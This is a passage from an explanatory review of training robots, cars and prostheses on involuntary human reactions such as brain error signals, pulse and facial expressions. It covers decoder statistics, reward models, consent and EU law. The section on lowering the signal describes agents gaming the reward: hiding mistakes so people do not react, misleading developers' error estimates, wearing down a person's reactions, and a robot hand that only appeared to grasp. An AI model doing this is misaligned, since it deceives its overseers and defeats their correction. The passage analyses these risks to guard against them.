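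Rewarding low effort may be the wrong goal for a patient in therapy. Assist-as-needed robots are designed to preserve the patient's own effort, but this reward favors reducing it. In the made-up example below, a robot can choose how much to help with an arm exercise. The last column shows a simple alternative, the patient's effort multiplied by the chance of finishing the exercise.

| Robot's help | Patient's muscle effort | Chance of finishing | Reward for low effort | Reward for successful effort |
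|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the work | 5% | 100% | **−5** | 5 |
| Moderate | 20% | 90% | −20 | **18** |
| None | 45% | 30% | −45 | 13.5 |

The first reward teaches the robot to do nearly all the work, so the patient gets little exercise. The second leads to moderate help. But simply rewarding effort creates a problem, because a robot can also make a patient work harder by pushing against them. To avoid a similar problem, Yuan and colleagues switched off the reward for a natural hip movement in their third stage of training, because the exoskeleton could have exploited it by resisting the hip instead of helping. More muscle activity can also come from the wrong muscles, as when a patient tenses the whole arm.

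Therapists can tell some of these cases apart by watching, and they know when a patient is too tired to continue, but a program that measures only total effort can't do either. It also can't use recovery itself as feedback, because recovery takes weeks or months and depends on much more than the robot. Effort during a session is only a stand-in for recovery, just as knee angle is for walking well. None of these experiments has yet shown that a robot trained on effort would help patients recover faster.

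Much of the recent research avoids this conflict by studying healthy people. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys work up to October 2026 and concentrates on exoskeletons that assist healthy adults, including rehabilitation methods only where the same principles apply. Those principles may cover how to measure a wearer's response and search for better settings, but whether the response should go up or down depends on why the person is wearing the device. A stroke patient might want an exoskeleton to save as much effort as possible on the way to the clinic, but as little as possible during the exercises there.

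## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of these reactions measures approval directly, so each is ambiguous. Less muscle effort can be a good or bad sign, depending on why a person wears the device. A brain response may mean that the person noticed an error or only that something surprised them, and a driver may take the wheel because of a pedestrian or a missed turn. In each case, someone has to decide how to turn the measurement into a number that a program will try to raise or lower.

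### The signals side by side

In the last column of the table, "yes" means that a machine changed its behaviour in response to people while they were taking part.

| What is measured | Delay | How often it arrives | What it may stand for | Equipment | Who took part | Loop closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error potential | 0.2 to 0.6 s | After each distinct action, if the person is watching | A noticed error, or surprise | Electrode cap, usually calibrated for each person | Mostly healthy adults; some patients in decoding tests | Yes, for a robot arm; with patients, only to correct a speller |
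| P3 brain response | 0.3 to 0.5 s | At each braking event | Surprise or effort | Cap with 64 electrodes | 20 drivers in a simulator | No |
| Blood oxygen in the brain | Lags behind brain activity | Continuously | Sense of risk | Infrared headset | 10 passengers in a simulator | Yes |
| Pulse | Can start before a collision | Every heartbeat | Stress | Fingertip sensor | 4 drivers in a simulator | No |
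| Facial movement | About 1.5 s in a game, 19 s at a coffee robot | Irregularly; some people never react | Disapproval, amusement or confusion | Camera | Mostly students and passers-by | Yes, in a game with 10 viewers |
| Supervisor's takeover | The supervisor's reaction time | Often at first, then less | Disagreement, with a correction | Wheel, pedals or keyboard | Drivers in simulators; one vehicle on a campus | Yes |
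| Takeover of a production car | Perhaps 2 s too late | Rarely | Danger, discomfort or a missed turn | The car's own sensors | Ordinary drivers and safety testers | No, only reconstructed scenes |
| Knee angle and timing | A few strides, for averaging | Every stride | Distance from a chosen gait | Sensors in the prosthesis | A few people with and without amputations | Yes |
| Muscle activity | A fraction of a second | Continuously | Effort of one muscle | Electrodes on the skin | One healthy man | Yes, between trials |
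| Breathing | Minutes | About once per six-minute walk | Effort of the whole body | Mask | Healthy adults | Yes, in searches for the best setting |

Takeovers are the only signal in these cases that shows the machine what it should have done instead. The others show only whether its behavior was better or worse. Among these, brain responses are the fastest but need the most equipment.

Error potentials seem to be the most useful signals for people who can't move or speak, but they have the least evidence from such people. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tabulate the experiments that established the different kinds of error potential, and the participants were healthy volunteers, often fewer than 20 per experiment. In experiments where people watched or controlled a machine, the error rate ranged from about 15% to 80%. When people only watched, the negative peaks came 250 to 500 milliseconds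 after the error, so a designer can't assume a particular delay for a new task.

### What a noisy reaction can teach

A decoder that is often wrong can still train an agent, and simple arithmetic shows how much error is acceptable. For 12 people who watched the maze game, Xu and colleagues' decoder flagged on average 73% of wrong moves and left 70% of right moves unflagged. These figures are lower than those in Agarwal's thesis, so they make a conservative example.

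Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every flag. A wrong move then costs 0.73 points on average. A right move costs 0.30, because the decoder wrongly flags 30% of right moves. The gap between them is

$$\text{sensitivity} - (1 - \text{specificity}) = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 = 0.43$$

The right move is still penalized less on average than a wrong one whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the flags are unrelated to the errors, as with a decoder that flags 30% of all moves at random. If they add up to less than 1, the agent learns to prefer the wrong moves.

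The gap only appears on average, so the agent needs to see each move several times. After $n$ independent observations of a wrong move and $n$ of a right one, the difference between their average penalties has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27 + 0.30 \times 0.70}{n}} = \frac{0.64}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With nine observations of each move, the standard error is 0.21, so the gap of 0.43 is just over two standard errors. The wrong move will then have more flags than the right one about 96% of the time.

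The next table applies the same calculation to other decoders. The last two rows assume that sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| Decoder | Sensitivity | Specificity | Gap | Observations of each move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm taught by gesture | 87% | 93% | 0.80 | 2 |
| Maze, best of 12 observers | 80% | 85% | 0.65 | 3 |
| Maze, average observer | 73% | 70% | 0.43 | 9 |
| Stroke patients, linear classifier on another day | 68% | 68% | 0.36 | 14 |
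| Maze, worst of 12 observers | 60% | 56% | 0.16 | 76 |
| Unfamiliar faces, competition baseline | 50.4% | 50.4% | 0.008 | about 31,000 |

The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a decoder with half the gap needs roughly four times as many. The worst maze observer would have to watch about 25 times as long as the best one to teach the same thing, which is a strong reason to test a person's signals before relying on them. The face-reading baseline is only slightly better than chance, and a person would have to watch too many mistakes for it to be useful in practice.

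The maze recordings contained 71 different wrong moves, counting each combination of position and direction separately, so observing each one nine times would take 639 mistakes. If one move in five were wrong, an observer would have to watch about 3,200 moves, or 80 minutes of play, even if the mistakes were spread evenly. Xu and colleagues used about 500 labels per person. Their agents therefore can't have relied on averaging alone, and must have got much of their information from the game's own reward and from generalising between similar positions.

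### When most flags are false

The share of flags that are true depends on how often the agent errs. If 20% of its moves are wrong, 100 moves produce on average 14.6 true flags ($20 \times 0.73$) and 24 false ones ($80 \times 0.30$), so only 38% of the flags are true. The share falls as the agent improves:

| Wrong moves | True flags per 100 moves | False flags per 100 moves | Share of flags that are true |
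|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.5 | 15.0 | 71% |
| 20% | 14.6 | 24.0 | 38% |
| 5% | 3.7 | 28.5 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 29.7 | 2% |

This doesn't reverse the ranking of the moves, because the average penalty for a wrong move is still 0.43 higher than for a right one. But the agent now makes few wrong moves, so it gets little new information about them, while false flags keep disturbing what it has already learned. For 38% of flags to remain correct at an error rate of 5%, the decoder's specificity would have to rise from 70% to about 94%.

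False flags also make long routes look bad. If a safe detour takes ten extra steps, all of them correct, it costs an extra 3 points in false flags, which could outweigh the benefit of the detour. A designer who knows the decoder's error rates can remove this bias by replacing the flag $\hat{e}$ (1 or 0) with

$$\tilde{e} = \frac{\hat{e} - 0.30}{0.43}$$

which averages 1 for wrong moves and 0 for right ones. The detour then costs nothing extra on average. However, single readings become noisier: for a right move, the standard deviation of $\tilde{e}$ is 1.07, larger than the difference the agent is trying to detect. The correction also stops working properly if the decoder's error rates change during the session.

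There are good reasons to rely on human reactions early in training and fade them out later. Early on, the agent makes many mistakes, so most flags may be correct, and it has no other information about the task. Later, it has its own experience to learn from. When Xu and colleagues replaced their fading weight with a constant one, training was slower and less stable, though they tested this with signals from only two observers.

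Two things could weaken the case for fading out human feedback. As the agent improves, its mistakes become rarer and more surprising, so the brain response to them may get stronger and the decoder more sensitive. Fading also discards any preference that the task reward leaves out, such as a passenger's dislike of hard braking.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a decoder can teach the agent. When 20% of moves are wrong, the example decoder is right 71% of the time. A decoder that never flagged a move as wrong would be right 80% of the time, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

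### Mistakes that averaging can't remove

The figure of nine observations assumes that the decoder's mistakes are independent, but nine viewings by one tired person in a few minutes probably aren't. If the correlation between readings of the same move is $\rho$, then $n$ readings are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the agent needs 81 readings to get the benefit of nine. With a correlation of 0.12, it can never get there, because the formula levels off at $1/0.12 \approx 8.3$.

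Mistakes that depend on the situation are worse. Suppose an observer mistakes a necessary detour for an error and a dead end for the right way. The decoder flags the detour as an error 73% of the time and the dead end 30%. After nine observations of each, the agent will probably rank the dead end above the detour. After a hundred, it almost certainly will, and it will be more confident in that wrong ranking.

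Xu and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy depends on the situation. Their decoder recognised 77% of the mistakes in which the agent moved to a wrong square and 72% of those in which it stayed where it was, for example by walking into a wall. Nine of the ten easiest mistakes to detect were moves to a wrong square. The researchers conclude that people's brains register some errors as worse than others. They also found that accuracy varied more between different wrong moves than between different right ones, but this is weaker evidence because, if wrong moves were rarer, each average would rest on fewer recordings and would vary more for that reason alone.

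A difference of five percentage points is harmless in a maze. In traffic, the differences are likely to be much bigger, and an agent could learn a lot about sudden errors but little about gradual ones, such as a slow drift towards the kerb. Using several observers helps if they notice different things, but not if they all overlook the same hazard, such as a cyclist in the blind spot.

### Reading people live or modelling them once

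Most of these projects had to choose between measuring a person's reactions throughout training and recording people's reactions for a while to train a reward model that could replace them for the rest of training. The arm that learned hand gestures used its user's live reactions, while the cars trained on pulse and brain responses used reward models.

A model's main advantage is that it can score every step of a long training run. The standard driving agents in the takeover experiments trained for a million steps, which is nearly 28 hours at ten steps per second, and no passenger would wear electrodes for that long. In the maze experiment, the reward model reduced the number of brain readings by between 66% and 83%, depending on the person. Agents trained with it also learned faster than agents that received a reading for every step. However, that comparison changes two things at once, because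 the agents given live readings received a fixed penalty for each flag, whereas the model also smoothed out inconsistent labels.

The choice of recordings also matters, because the model learns little about good moves if the observer sees only random play, or about mistakes if the observer sees only good play. Xu and colleagues generated theirs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that mostly tries moves that have led to wins but also explores neglected ones. They also compared their model with a simpler one, a set of networks trained directly on the yes-or-no labels. The simpler model helped less, and its benefit shrank as the decoder's error rate rose.

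A reward model reflects the people and situations in its recordings, and both can change. A passenger who tensed up on the first day may relax by the tenth, and someone with a new prosthesis may come to prefer a faster gait. A network trained on a braking car ahead will still output a number for a child beside the road, even though nothing in its training supports that number. Live reading picks up changes in what a person wants, but changed conditions can still make it less accurate, because its decoder is also trained on earlier recordings. For the maze, a decoder trained on the simplest game, Wobble, had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the maze itself.

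The agent also tends to choose actions that the model overrates. Suppose it chooses among ten equally good manoeuvres, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The manoeuvre with the highest prediction will look about 0.15 better than it is, or about 0.32 better if there are a thousand to choose from. The longer an agent searches, the more of its apparent success may come from such errors. The driving network that drifted towards paths its scorer misjudged probably had this problem.

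A sensible compromise is to periodically show people what the agent does now and retrain the model on their reactions. Expert Intervention Learning already works like this, with a supervisor present at every drive. For a car on the road, this could happen at each software update, and for someone in rehabilitation, in a short session every few weeks. No group has yet tested how quickly such a model goes out of date.

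### Lowering the signal without helping the person

An agent rewarded for drawing fewer bad reactions can earn that reward by performing better, by doing less, or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Both the car that found a calm spot and stayed there and the exoskeleton that learned to apply almost no torque did less.

Mistakes that are harder to notice are a bigger problem, because the agent then appears to be improving. Take the agent that makes 20 mistakes in 100 moves and gets 38.6 flags on average. It could change in one of two ways:

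| Agent's behaviour | Mistakes | Share of mistakes detected | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 73% | 38.6 |
| Corrects five mistakes | 15 | 73% | 36.5 |
| Makes the same number of mistakes, but less obviously | 20 | 50% | **34.0** |

The reward favours the third agent. It would also mislead the developers, who can normally estimate the true error rate from the flags:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - 0.30}{0.43}$$

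For the original agent, this correctly gives 20%. For the third, it gives 9%, so the developers would think the agent had halved its mistakes.

An agent can learn to make mistakes that people don't react to without understanding people. Trial and error is enough, as long as some mistakes get fewer reactions than others. A car could learn to drift gradually instead of swerving, and a robot that learned from faces could learn to make its mistakes while its user looks at a phone. In 2017 OpenAI described a robot hand that had learned from people's judgments of video clips. It held its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Those judgments were explicit, but people who only react seem at least as easy to fool, since their reactions depend entirely on what they notice.

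While an agent trains against a finished reward model, it can exploit the model's errors but can't influence anyone. If it learns from a person's live reactions, it can also change the person, for instance by making so many mistakes that they stop reacting. The risk of exploitation also grows with the number of things the agent controls. A program that only steers has few ways to calm a passenger, but one that also controlled the music, the windows and the information on the screen could lower the passenger's pulse without driving any better.

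The usual protection is to combine the reward from human reactions with a task reward, so that an agent can't succeed by doing nothing. This works only if the task reward is large enough, and the agent can still hide mistakes that the task reward doesn't penalize.

Another option is potential-based reward shaping, which Xu and colleagues mention as an established way to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Instead of paying the agent for being in a good state, it pays for moving to a better one:

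$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the value of the current state, $\Phi(s')$ the value of the next one, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Suppose $\Phi$ is predicted calm, and a car parks forever in a spot where it is 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an ordinary reward of 0.9 per step would add up to 90. The shaped reward is $-0.009$ per step and adds up to $-0.9$. Any other policy that starts in the same spot also ends up with a total of $-0.9$, so the car gains nothing by parking, though the shaping can still guide it early in training. The drawback is the same as with fading. A passenger's wish for a gentler ride can't affect the final policy unless the task reward includes it.

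Developers can estimate how many mistakes are hidden by occasionally asking explicit questions. If they ask about 100 randomly chosen moves and get honest, accurate answers, they will hear about roughly 20 mistakes, give or take 4, compared with the 9 they would expect from the flags. A driver could answer one question per trip. The answers won't be perfect. In the online maze experiment, 40% of responses at the slowest speed came from workers who said they had marked every move correctly, although the group as a whole caught fewer than half of the wrong moves. For a patient who can't answer, a therapist or relative could judge short recordings instead.

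The agent should never train on these answers. If it does, it will be rewarded for making them favourable too, and the developers will lose their independent check. The same applies to other measures of success, such as completed routes or a patient's progress over several months.

### Consent to signals people can't withhold

A person who objects to training a machine can refuse to press a button, but can withhold involuntary signals such as a pulse or a brain response only by taking off the sensor or covering the camera. These signals also contain more information than the machine needs, so a recording made to detect errors could reveal tiredness, illness or a reaction to something outside the window.

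Telling people what their reactions will be used for can also change how they react. If the viewers in the EMPATHIC experiments had known that their faces would be used to teach a machine, some would probably have grimaced on purpose, and their reactions would have become explicit advice. Getting full consent therefore conflicts somewhat with getting natural reactions, at least in the first few minutes.

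In the European Union, the main rules are in the AI Act, which defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret both "biometric data" and "emotions" broadly. They count EEG, heartbeat and gait as biometric data, and surprise and satisfaction as emotions. Pain and fatigue are physical states and don't count as emotions. Detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition, but inferring from it that the person is happy does.

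Under this reading, a prosthesis that measures knee angles or an exoskeleton that measures muscle effort isn't recognising emotions, but a car that infers stress from a pulse probably is. Error potentials are harder to classify, because noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion or an intention, although dissatisfaction would be. A network like the one in EMPATHIC, which predicts rewards from faces without labelling emotions, is also borderline. The guidelines warn against calling emotions "attitudes" to avoid the ban, so renaming the output may not be enough.

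What the law allows then depends on who the person is:

- **People who drive for work.** The guidelines say that a workplace can be a car, so the ban covers taxi drivers and safety drivers. An employer may monitor stress where it creates a specific danger, but may not use the data for anything else. Training a car's driving style on a safety driver's stress would therefore be hard to justify.
- **Private drivers and passengers.** The ban doesn't apply to them, but the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk.
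- **Patients.** The guidelines place care robots and emotion recognition by medical practitioners outside the ban, though they ask for safeguards if the system might also pick up the staff.

The detailed requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

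Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's *Article 50* text has required anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, at the latest when they first encounter it. Violations can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty also covers recordings analysed later, but it doesn't include explaining the system's purpose. A passenger could therefore learn that a car reads emotions without learning, under this article, that the car is training on them. EU data protection law also applies and generally requires companies to state why they collect personal data.

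Enforcement of the ban had barely begun about a year after it took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that authorities had not announced any action over the prohibited practices by then, and that responsibility is divided among many national bodies.

Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive. The European Commission's guidelines cite a 2024 paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor that discusses proposed "neurorights", such as a right to mental privacy.

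None of these rules fully solves the problem of patients who can't speak or move. A brain signal could be most useful to them, but they are also the least able to ask for the decoder to be switched off. A relative or guardian may be able to consent at the start, but the patient should also be able to withdraw consent. One practical safeguard would be to agree on a stop signal before each session, such as a long blink or a glance to one side, and to end the session if the patient can no longer give it.
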